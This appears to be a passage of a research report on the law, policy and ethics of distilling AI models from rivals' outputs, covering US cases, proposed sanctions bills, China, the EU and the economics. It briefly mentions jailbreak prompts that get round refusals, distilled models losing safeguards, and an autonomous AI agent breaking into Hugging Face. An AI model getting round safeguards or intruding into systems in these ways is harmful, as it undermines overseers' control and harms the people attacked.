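Henderson and Lemley's strongest argument is that many courts should refuse to enforce the bans. Contract law in the United States is state law, and federal law overrides conflicting state law. The Copyright Act bars states from creating rights "equivalent" to those of a copyright owner, such as the right to control copying. Congress also left some material, including facts and text without a human author, free for anyone to use. In Henderson and Lemley's view, a provider that forbids customers to train on such text uses a contract to give itself the control that Congress withheld.

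They also object that the bans are one-sided. AI companies train on text from billions of web pages, sometimes against the websites' terms, and defend this as fair use, but forbid anyone to learn from their models in the same way.

*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the main obstacle to this argument. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings, which have no copyright, under a licence that limited buyers of the cheaper version to non-commercial use. Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings. The Seventh Circuit appeals court enforced the licence, reasoning that "a simple two-party contract" differs from a copyright because it binds only the people who agree to it.

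A distiller with an account is in much the same position as Zeidenberg, since both bought material that nobody owned, accepted a limit on its use and then used it to compete with the seller. A court that follows *ProCD* would probably enforce OpenAI's ban. Henderson and Lemley reply that the court considered only whether the contract was equivalent to copyright. It did not decide whether enforcing the licence would undermine the purposes of copyright law, although the parties had argued the point. *ProCD* also involved a restriction on commercial use, which works much like charging businesses a higher price, whereas a ban on competitors excludes them at any price unless the provider agrees otherwise.

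Other courts have gone the opposite way. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the website Genius accused Google of copying song lyrics that Genius's users had transcribed. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms. The Second Circuit rejected the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law already governs. Henderson and Lemley consider Genius's situation almost the same as distillation.

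*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) supports them with broader reasoning. Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X and sold them. The posts belonged to X's users, and X had only permission to display them. Judge William Alsup, a trial judge in California, ruled that federal copyright law overrode X's claims over this collecting and selling. He gave three reasons:

- X would gain a right to exclude others from posts it did not own.
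- People who copied the posts would lose the defence of fair use.
- X would take private control of material that copyright leaves free, such as user names and "likes".

Henderson and Lemley think the AI companies' bans fail for all three reasons, but the reasons don't apply equally well. The third fits best, because a ban would let a provider control text that nobody owns. The second, about fair use, matters less because distillers rarely need that defense. The first is also weaker, because X's posts were already public, while a model's answer doesn't exist until a customer asks for it.

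Alsup objected to X imposing standard terms on hundreds of millions of users, and said he was not concerned with an "arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". A developer that clicked through OpenAI's standard terms could therefore use his reasoning more easily than one that had negotiated a contract.

The result may depend on where the case is heard. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Second and Sixth Circuits reject *ProCD*'s approach, the Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh have tended to follow it, and the law in the Ninth, which covers California, is uncertain. OpenAI's agreement requires customers outside Europe to bring any dispute that goes to court in San Francisco, so the least settled law would apply to many of its disputes.

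A lawsuit would also be risky for the provider. Losing could set a precedent that encourages other distillers, while winning could give websites a ruling to use against AI companies that collected training text in breach of the sites' terms. Henderson and Lemley suggest that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may be better off if courts refuse to enforce most of these restrictions, which may help explain why they had not sued.

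### When access becomes a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against computer intrusion, forbids obtaining information from a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue. For years many courts held that people exceeded their authorised access if they did anything the computer's owner had forbidden. On that reading, a customer who broke a provider's terms could have committed a crime.

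The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason for the search was improper. The test is whether the user entered a part of the system that was closed to him. The Court worried that the broader reading would turn ordinary breaches of website terms into crimes.

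A distiller that signs up under its own name, pays and asks a million questions is in a similar position. Its purpose breaks the contract, but the provider gave it access and sent it the answers.

Prompts that get round a model's refusals are a harder case. Some lawyers argue that a refusal closes off part of the model, so anyone who gets past it has entered without permission. Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch, because the person only rephrases a question and does not break through a password or other software restriction. The argument might be somewhat stronger when a prompt extracts reasoning that the provider hides from every customer. A separate law against bypassing digital locks is unlikely to help providers, because it protects copyrighted works, and in 2024 the Copyright Office took the view that getting round a model's safeguards does not violate it.

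The legal position changes once the provider has told a distiller to stay out. Sokhansanj thinks that returning through false accounts, misrepresented credentials or proxies could violate the act, because the distiller is then evading a restriction on access itself. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) supports this. Power Ventures kept collecting data from Facebook, with users' consent, after Facebook had sent it a letter demanding that it stop and blocked its IP addresses. The court held that breaking Facebook's terms alone would not have made Power Ventures liable, but that continuing after the letter did.

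Sokhansanj's own example is *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld convictions under the act. The defendants used other people's credentials to log in to a public state website and extract protected records. The case is closer to that of a distiller who uses stolen or borrowed accounts than one who registers as an invented customer. The records in *Cuomo* were also closed to the defendants, while a banned distiller gets the same kind of answers that any customer can buy. A court would have to decide whether shutting out a particular person is enough for liability under the act when almost everyone else can buy the information.

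A distiller who lied when signing up but had never been banned is a more doubtful case. The provider might argue that it would have refused the distiller under its real name, while the distiller might argue that the lie only broke the terms. For the clearer kind of claim, a provider would need records showing that it had closed an account and that the same people had knowingly come back. Anthropic's evidence linking thousands of accounts through payment methods and metadata could help show this. A company suing under the act must also show a loss of at least $5,000 in a year, which the cost of investigating a large network of accounts could easily exceed.

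### Whether a ban on building rivals harms competition

Competition law limits what a provider can demand, but it rarely requires a company to serve a rival. The analytics company hiQ, which collected public LinkedIn profiles, argued that LinkedIn was using its control of the data to shut out competition. In 2020 a California court found those antitrust arguments implausible, although it had ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking hiQ on other grounds. Courts are especially reluctant to call a service essential if others can reasonably reproduce it. A distiller shut out of Claude would struggle to show that Claude is essential while it could use other strong models.

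A provider that sells to almost everyone but makes customers promise not to compete may face more difficulty under competition law. Henderson and Lemley say that courts are warier of such conditions than of a plain refusal to deal. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), for example, the plaintiffs claimed that LinkedIn gave better access to its data to companies that agreed not to compete with it. The judge allowed the claim to proceed but did not rule on its merits.

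How much a provider's ban on distillation affects competition depends partly on the alternatives. Developers can train on the outputs of open-weight models whose licences allow it, or pay people to write examples, which makes it harder to argue that one provider's ban keeps rivals out of the market. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all impose similar bans, so a developer that wants a closed frontier model as its teacher can't simply switch to a provider with looser terms. This similarity doesn't prove that the companies agreed on their terms, since each has its own reason to stop customers from copying its model cheaply.

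The providers' best defence is that without a ban they would have less reason to spend heavily on new models. This defence is weaker against a small company building a specialised product than against a direct rival, and OpenAI's wording can cover both. In *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, Guan considers antitrust potentially decisive but legally undeveloped, and warns that uncertainty can discourage investment in frontier research and let established companies use lawsuits strategically.

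American officials have shown more interest in the distillers. In February 2025 Melissa Holyoak, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, said that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on OpenAI's outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies.

### Sharing information about distillers

A distiller banned by OpenAI can move to Anthropic, so providers have good reason to warn one another. Some of this already happens, since other companies had seen, on their own systems, some of the actors Anthropic accused in February 2026. Antitrust law makes such contact delicate because the companies are competitors. If they exchanged prices or product plans, or agreed to refuse the same customers, they could face claims of colluding to limit competition.

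Sokhansanj supports a narrow legal protection for sharing information about distillers. One possible basis is the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the exemption had been extended to 30 September 2026 while Congress considered a longer renewal. Unless Congress extended it again, exchanges after that date are not exempt.

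Even when in force, the exemption only partly covers distillation. The act's definition of a cyber threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Information about stolen credentials or attempts to bypass a security control would probably qualify, but the name of a customer who only trained a rival model on answers it had paid for probably would not. Sokhansanj therefore suggests official guidance on how the exemption applies, or a new law for the purpose.

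Without an exemption, some sharing may still be lawful. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed competing cement makers to exchange information about customers who abused their contracts to get cement at favourable prices. It held that companies could gather and share information to protect themselves from fraud. The closest modern equivalent would be a list of fraudulent accounts and the networks behind them, with each provider deciding for itself how to respond. A joint list of companies to refuse because they build competing models would be much harder to defend.

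## Government measures and the law outside the United States

Governments can go further than closing a distiller's accounts, as a provider can, and cut the company off from chips, banks and foreign customers. By early December 2026 the United States had accused several Chinese companies of distillation and drafted penalties, but it is not known to have penalised any company for distillation. China's government encourages distillation as an industrial technique. The European Union deals with distillation only through general laws on trade secrets, competition and AI.

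### The April memorandum

Michael Kratsios set out the American policy in memo NSTM-4, which he sent to federal agencies on 23 April 2026. According to Asia Times, he described campaigns that use "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection and use jailbreaking to expose proprietary information. He also wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the models they build, according to ASIS International. The published experiments on safeguards do not show whether anyone has done this on purpose.

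Kratsios objected to how the copiers got access, not to the technique. Sokhansanj notes that he called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing smaller open models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) lists the memorandum's four commitments. The administration will:

- tell American AI companies what it learns about the tactics and the people involved;
- help those companies coordinate their defences;
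- work with them on best practices for detecting and stopping large-scale distillation;
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

These commitments bind only the government, and only loosely. The memorandum does not forbid anyone to distil a model, and the White House announced no sanctions with it. The next day the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told American diplomats to warn other governments. In June President Trump signed another memorandum, NSPM-11, mainly to get the armed forces to adopt AI faster. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reported that NSPM-11 also directs military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from Chinese distillation.

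### How Congress would define the act

Penalties specific to distillation would need a law, and each chamber of the U.S. Congress has a bill. Republican Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in April. Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, in August.

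The bills define a "model extraction attack" in almost the same words. It means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation, in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model, in any one of three ways:

1. getting round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
2. using fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
3. breaking terms of use that specifically prohibit training or improving another model on the outputs.

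Since any one of these is enough, a customer who pays under their own name still commits an "attack" by training a model against the provider's terms. Training that follows the terms, or that the provider has authorised, is not an attack. A provider could therefore widen or narrow what the government punishes by editing its terms. Neither bill requires the terms to be enforceable in court, and Henderson and Lemley argue that many courts should refuse to enforce them.

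The Center for Data Innovation (2026), which supports legislation on distillation, criticises the House bill's definition as too broad because it relies so heavily on terms of service. The first two ways would cover most of what Anthropic alleges, including the false accounts and the access from countries where it does not sell Claude. Deleting the third would limit the bills to deception and evasion, which are much more widely agreed to be wrong.

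Officials could infer that someone queried a model for training purposes from the volume and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular skills, the coordinated use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on similar clues when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The Senate bill sets no standard of proof for these findings and no procedure of its own for companies to contest them.

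Both bills mainly target companies that are based in China or Russia or have parent companies there. They also cover any other foreign person who carries out such an attack, wherever they live. A start-up in Paris that trained a model on Claude's answers in violation of Anthropic's terms could therefore face sanctions, while an American start-up that did the same could not. Musk's admission about xAI and OpenAI would have no consequences under either bill.

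The bills protect only closed models with American owners. They would not cover Moonshot's alleged use of GPT-oss-20b, which the agencies included in their September advisory, because OpenAI publishes that model's weights.

### What would happen to a company that officials named

Neither bill makes distillation a crime. The government would have 180 days to investigate, and would then list those it held responsible in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The financial penalties restrict what others may do with a named company. If the Commerce Department puts a company on its Entity List, exporters need a licence to send it American technology. Blocking sanctions go further by freezing the company's property in the United States and forbidding Americans to do business with it.

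| | House bill, as introduced | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Department in charge of the assessment | State | Commerce |
| Entity List | A committee of agencies votes on whether to add a company | Commerce must add every company the assessments identify |
| Blocking sanctions | The President may impose them | The President must impose them |
| Way out | Officials can decline to act | The President can waive penalties after certifying to Congress that this serves the national interest |

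As introduced, the House bill appears to require the Entity List vote only for companies that officials identify after completing the first assessment. A company that stopped distilling in time might avoid that vote, though it could still face blocking sanctions. The House committee amended the bill before approving it, so the final wording may differ.

Just Security's article, written before the Senate bill appeared, defends letting the President decide whether to impose penalties. Washington can then offer to withhold a penalty in return for a promise to stop, whereas an automatic penalty leaves little to bargain with. The Senate bill's waiver restores some of that bargaining room, but the President would have to justify each use to Congress in writing. One advantage of automatic penalties is that a government in the middle of trade talks can't quietly ignore the findings.

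Both bills also cover foreign resellers who knowingly give people in restricted countries access to closed models, but exempt services that only help people in those countries reach the open internet. The reseller provision may be the most practical part of the bills, since false accounts made the alleged campaigns possible.

American companies would bear some of the burden. Cloud providers would have to check their customers against the lists. Just Security also predicts hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. If the government blocked Moonshot's property, for example, a firm already running a downloaded copy of Kimi would need to know whether it could keep using it. Chen and Li reported that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

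### Where the measures stood in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 to 0 on 22 April, but The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283* (2026) records no vote by the full House. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill. The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee on 5 August (GovInfo, 2026).

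The most likely route for either was the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures. In July the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, by a vote of 50 to 46, and Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends* (2026) reports that later attempts that month also failed. Senators therefore had no chance to add measures on the floor, and party leaders settled the final package in private.

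On 4 December Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the leaders had approved three bills on chips and chip-making equipment for that package. The report did not mention a distillation bill. Tim Scott, the Banking Committee chairman who gave the last approval, also sponsors the BLADE Act, so if the package has no distillation bill, his lack of interest is unlikely to be the reason. The package's text was not yet public and could still include something on distillation.

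Two smaller proposals would help companies defend themselves instead of punishing anyone. In July Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would let AI companies work together against espionage and distillation (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). The Congressional Record shows that they also filed a similar text as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill, which never reached the floor. A bipartisan bill announced in October would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

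Companies say they need legal protection to share information about distillation. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what they told one another. Regulators could reduce that uncertainty without Congress, as they did in 2014 with a statement that antitrust law should not obstruct sharing information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, has asked for a similar statement on distillation.

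The US government does not need a new law to punish a company. The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. Just Security argued in March that the evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already met that standard. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, not for distillation.

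Fear of retaliation may partly explain the delay. China has already restricted exports of critical minerals, and the United States lacks the capacity to process enough heavy rare earths itself. The two presidents were also due to meet in Shenzhen in November. It is not publicly known whether either consideration held the Commerce Department back.

### Distillation and the limits on chips

The case for treating distillation as a security problem rests largely on export controls on chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to keep a lead in computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the House bill, calls distillation a loophole in the export controls because it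 lets Chinese developers benefit from American chips without importing any.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it many times. But the team still needs its own chips for pre-training and most of reinforcement learning, so distillation weakens the limits on chips without cancelling them.

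A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November closed a different gap, which had let Chinese companies use restricted chips by renting them in other countries. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains that exporters now need a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. A data centre operator may also need one to start using its existing chips for such a customer. The rule applies to computing power, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that only sends questions to an American model.

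The chip bills in the defence package would tighten these limits. One would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months and address remote access to chips in overseas data centres. Another would require a way of tracking exported chips. As a side effect, tighter limits would make American models' answers more valuable to Chinese developers. Putting a company on the Entity List for distillation would have the same side effect, because it would restrict the company's access to chips but would not close any false accounts.

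This is a good reason to coordinate the two policies, as IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) recommends, but they have not always been coordinated. In January 2026 the administration loosened its policy on Nvidia's H200 chip to allow sales to China case by case. Three months later, Kratsios complained that Chinese companies were taking American capabilities by other means. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China.

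### China

China's commerce ministry presents the American complaints as an attempt to suppress competitors and monopolise computing power. An academic commentary from Fudan University (2026) similarly interprets the April memorandum as a new round of technology controls prompted by unease about China's open models.

The Chinese government also promotes distillation at home. In January 2026 eight agencies published a package of policies on AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models for industrial use. Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged techniques that reduce the need for computing power. A factory that needs a small, cheap model to spot faulty parts can distil one from Qwen or DeepSeek without involving an American company. The package is therefore poor evidence that Beijing directs the campaigns Washington complains about, although a policy that supports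 distillation in general does little to discourage them.

According to Reuters' sources, American Commerce Department officials warned at the July talks in Chengdu that collecting a model's answers could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property, and the Chinese side said it was open to acting in such cases. The offer may have little effect, because lawyers doubt that distillation violates intellectual property rights even under American law. An agreement on false accounts and the resale of access would avoid that problem, since neither government would have to decide who owns a model's answers.

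China's industry ministry is not known to have published the guidance that developers requested on collecting foreign models' outputs.

Chinese courts have begun to protect AI models from copying. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, in a case that did not involve distillation. Douyin had trained a model to turn pictures of people into comic-style images, and a rival camera app had offered the same effect using a model with the same structure and parameters. The court treated this as unfair competition because the rival had benefited from Douyin's investment without doing the work itself.

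That reasoning could help a provider more than American copyright law does, because it protects the investment in a model even if the provider does not own the model's answers. A distiller could reply that it never had the model's parameters and paid for its own training. The ruling does not settle which argument would win.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European trade secret law gives a distiller some protection. In *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, Jenkins (2026) points to recital 16 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which accepts reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product unless a contract forbids it. She sees no obvious reason to treat querying a public AI service differently. Like Sokhansanj, she doubts that a model's ordinary answers can be secret, and she sees the same problem under the British law on breach of confidence.

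The directive's exception for contracts helps providers, because their terms ban competing models. But Article 3 refers to a "legally valid" duty, so a distiller might escape the restriction if the term were invalid. Jenkins considers it debatable whether Anthropic's terms would count as unfair under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms. That directive protects consumers, so it would be little help to a company training a commercial model. A distiller that registered under false names would also struggle to argue that it had acquired anything lawfully.

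Jenkins raises a separate question under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on very large platforms the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". Article 6(7) requires them to let other companies' products work with their operating systems and virtual assistants. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped outside coding tools, including OpenCode and Cline, from using its cheaper Claude subscriptions. Developers who wanted to keep using those tools with Claude had to pay Anthropic's API prices, and Jenkins worries that this makes it harder to use several companies' models side by side.

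Article 6(7) of the EU's Digital Markets Act matters for competition but has little bearing on distillation, because a right to connect Claude to an outside tool would not include a right to train on Claude's outputs. The article also binds only designated gatekeepers, so it would not apply to Anthropic unless the company were designated as one.

The EU's AI Act makes some distillation harder to hide, though it does not forbid it. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market has to keep technical documentation, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Distillation produces a new model, so these duties apply to a distiller as they would to any other developer. The European Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, has a section on synthetic data, where developers name the general-purpose models that generated it. OpenAI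 or Anthropic could therefore learn from an accurate summary that someone had used its model as a teacher. A developer that had broken a provider's terms would have a reason to leave the name out.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification requires more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning requires far less. A small company that adapts an open-weight model, even one whose developer distilled it from Claude, would therefore usually have no duty under these rules to find out where the model's abilities came from.

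## When approximation is legitimate

A small company that adapts an open-weight model usually has no legal duty to find out whether that model learned from Claude without permission, but it may still wonder whether it should care. Learning from another model's outputs is legitimate if the learner can justify it to the people affected. The law is only a rough guide to legitimacy, since some lawful conduct is unfair and some breaches of contract harm nobody.

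### Who pays for the next model

Providers argue that copying makes frontier research a bad investment. A developer using reinforcement learning pays for many failed attempts, while a rival can later buy a good solution for the price of one answer. If rivals can sell a similar model before the first developer has recovered its costs, investors may stop paying for the research. Computer Weekly quoted OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities.

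Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, analysed this with a simple economic model. An incumbent sells a strong model, and a competitor buys its answers, trains a weaker model on them and sells it at a lower price. A user who values quality at $s$ gets a benefit of $sq - p$ from a model of quality $q$ at price $p$, and picks the model with the larger benefit, or neither.

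For example, suppose the incumbent offers quality 10 at a price of 5, the competitor offers quality 6 at a price of 2, and users' values of $s$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| | Incumbent alone | With the distilled rival |
|---|---|---|
| Users who choose the incumbent | 50% | 25% |
| Users who choose the rival | none | 42% |
| Users who choose neither | 50% | 33% |
| Incumbent's sales per potential user | 2.50 | 1.25 |
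| Average benefit per potential user | 1.25 | 1.46 |

Not counting what the competitor pays for answers, the incumbent loses half its sales to users, but users gain on average because many can now afford a model. Sen and colleagues found that distillation can help users in this way. They also found that a large enough penalty stops distillation if providers can detect it reliably, but that the incumbent may then charge monopoly prices. If detection fails, the incumbent can compete with the copier by distilling its own model into a cheap one, which is better for users.

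Their analysis treats the incumbent's quality as fixed, so it leaves out the harm providers warn about. In the example, if the lost sales stopped the incumbent from releasing a successor just 6 per cent better at the same price, users would be worse off than if the rival had never appeared. Nobody has measured whether distillation reduces research spending in this way.

Lemley's essay *Property, Intellectual Property, and Free Riding* gives the classic reply that producers rarely capture all the value they create, and people invest anyway. A homeowner who plants a garden can't charge the neighbours for the view. On this reasoning, free-riding is a problem only if it leaves developers too little return to make the research worthwhile.

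Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, published after Kimi K3's release, argues that the leading American companies will have enough business. They had more demand than they could serve, and K3 reportedly needed so many more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol that its lower price per token hardly mattered. Providers can also protect themselves, and if the sharp fall in harvested data reported in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) lasts, the case for a new legal right to stop copying is weaker. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic gave up significant revenue by turning distillers away, so at least some of them had been paying.

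### Deceiving the provider

Deceiving a provider wrongs it even if the provider loses no money. Anthropic decided not to sell Claude in China, and a customer there who invents an identity overrides that decision. The deception can also harm other people. Anthropic says the resellers that supplied the accused companies opened accounts with stolen credit cards and used API keys stolen from legitimate businesses.

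The reply is that lying to get an answer doesn't make it wrong to learn from the answer. Variant's *License to Distill* separates how a developer obtains outputs from what it does with them, and argues that Anthropic blurs the two. Variant is an investment firm that wants distillation to stay legal as a check on the largest companies, but its distinction is sound. An honest customer and an impostor may train on identical text, so this objection applies only to the use of false accounts, not to the training.

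A Chinese developer with no honest way to buy Claude has reason to resent the restriction, but that is a poor excuse for fraud, because the developer can use an open-weight model as the teacher or pay people to write examples.

### Capabilities without safeguards

Distillation may also endanger people outside the dispute. Anthropic says its own research shows that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Once a developer publishes the distilled model's weights, nobody can recall them. The Tribune reports that Anthropic cites Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as an example, which American government testers judged the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks.

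States may also lose control. Anthropic warns that foreign developers can pass distilled capabilities to armies and surveillance agencies. In February it reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer users away from these subjects.

There is little evidence that distillation removes safeguards, and models without American filters can also protect people. Stratechery describes how an automated AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. American models' safeguards could not distinguish the security team from the attackers, so the team ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 log entries.

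The safety argument also proves less about distillation than it seems to. A dangerous open-weight model is just as dangerous if its developer never queried a rival, so the argument supports limits on releasing any such model. The argument is most persuasive about harms that would threaten everyone, such as biological weapons. People outside the United States have less reason to accept an argument for preserving an American lead.

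### Ordinary competition

Defenders of distillation point out that companies have always studied one another's products. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks told Reuters in January 2025, in a report carried by Asia Financial, that learning from rivals was "par for the course". He compared it to carmakers buying and examining each other's engines, and said that Databricks does not distil models whose terms forbid it.

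The comparison leaves out how much work the copier has to do. A carmaker that takes apart a rival's engine must still design and manufacture its own, which gives the rival time to profit, whereas a distiller can train directly on a rival's answers. How much this matters depends on how long the original developer stays ahead. Most estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. That lead is short, but it may be long enough to earn a good deal of money in a market where new models quickly replace old ones.

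### Keeping AI out of a few hands

Only a few companies have the money and staff to build a frontier model from scratch. Variant expects their advantage to grow, because each generation of models helps build the next. It sees distillation as a way for smaller companies to catch up. Sokhansanj adds that frontier developers have themselves relied on open-source software, published research and their users' data. He argues that letting them learn from everyone while stopping others from learning from them would concentrate economic power further.

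But distillation doesn't necessarily spread power. Anthropic attributes the most copying to Alibaba, an established company. A company that learns mainly from a rival's answers may remain dependent on that rival. The investor Kevin Xu, cited in Interconnects, suggests that Chinese developers who rely on distillation may never learn the techniques needed to take the lead. If so, distillation brings more companies near the frontier without enabling many of them to challenge the leaders.

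### Research and small open models

Academic groups and small companies have a stronger claim, because many of them couldn't do their work without text generated by another model. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and that Olmo learned from a mixture of open and closed ones. Sequoia Capital cites figures showing that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Lambert expects that replacing the Chinese models would take more than six months, and that many researchers would move away from open models in the meantime.

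Much of this learning is indirect. Lambert's example is a model trained on text from a PDF converter that itself learned from a GPT model. A ban that included such cases would cover much ordinary research.

Providers can reply that researchers need an exemption, but that this doesn't justify letting commercial rivals train on the same outputs. They can also say that researchers could use open-weight models as teachers, though that reply is awkward if those models were themselves trained on closed models' outputs without permission. Anthropic gets very little protection from a rule that stops an American university from training on Claude's outputs but lets it train on the outputs of another model that was trained on Claude's.

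### The charge of double standards

Critics of the providers ask why companies that trained on other people's work without permission should object when someone learns from theirs. Anthropic has faced this charge most often because of how it collected books. A judge found that it had saved more than 7 million pirated copies in a "central library". Authors sued in 2024, and the trial was due in December 2025, with potential damages of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

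Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion instead, and a federal judge gave final approval in July 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026) put the payment at about $3,000 for each eligible work. About 350 authors opted out, some hoping to win more on their own. The payment was for the pirated copies, not the training. The court had ruled that the training was fair use, as was Anthropic's practice of buying millions of printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages.

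*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) found that much of the public reaction was mockery. Jenkins likened Anthropic to a cat that reports another cat for fishing from the same pier. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own and received no answer.

In 2023 Anthropic told the US Copyright Office that training on copyrighted works "does not prevent the sale of the original works". A distiller could say the same about training on Claude's outputs, since Anthropic still sells Claude. Anthropic might reply that a student model competes directly with Claude, while Claude does not replace a novel. But one judge has warned that AI-written books could flood the market for human ones. Anthropic also told a court that no developer could license enough text to train a model like Claude "at any price".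 Distillers can't easily make that argument, because they can train on the outputs of open-weight models without asking permission.

Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic is a closer parallel because it concerns terms of service. Reddit accused Anthropic of violating its user agreement by collecting its pages, and of bypassing its safeguards. According to Variant, Anthropic argued that federal copyright law displaced Reddit's contract claims. A federal court rejected that argument in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court. To enforce its own terms against a distiller, Anthropic would probably have to argue that copyright law does not displace such claims.

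The charge shows that providers can't consistently claim that learning from another's work requires permission. It also weakens the argument that providers' effort entitles them to control what others learn, since the writers' effort came first. Legislators therefore have good reason to be wary of letting providers define the offence.

The double standard does not excuse the distillers. A company that opens accounts with stolen cards wrongs the cardholders, who took nothing from any author. The safety risks would be the same if Anthropic had licensed every book it used. The student model's developer also benefits indirectly from those books without paying the books' authors.

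Lawmakers could make the standard consistent by requiring everyone to pay, including AI companies that train on books, or by letting everyone learn freely. Stratechery prefers the second option and proposes an American law that would declare collecting training data fair use and void terms that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. The law would give providers legal certainty and smaller developers access, but authors would lose claims they are still pursuing in court.

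### Seven cases

The table judges seven common practices, mainly under American law.

| Practice | Effective? | Lawful? | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling one's own model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distilling an open-weight model under a permissive licence | Yes | Yes, within the licence | Usually |
| Using a paid API for a product that does not compete | Yes, especially for narrow tasks | Usually, but some terms may forbid all training | Yes |
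| Using a paid API to build a rival, against the terms | Often | Probably a breach of contract, though courts may not enforce the ban | Disputed |
| Training on outputs a third party published | Depends on the selection | Usually | Usually, if the people involved agreed to publication |
| Using false identities after a ban | Often | Probably not | No |
| Forwarding customers' requests to another provider without telling them | Probably, but there are no public measurements | Doubtful, depending on privacy law and what customers accepted | No |

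A developer that distills its own model takes nothing from a rival. Authors may still object to how the developer trained the original model, but distilling it does them no further wrong. Users can expect the developer to check whether the smaller model has kept the original model's safeguards.

Distilling an open-weight model is legitimate when its developer has invited it in the licence. Strong evidence that the model gained its abilities through fraud is a reason to distil a different one. An unproven accusation is a weaker reason, particularly if it comes from a competitor.

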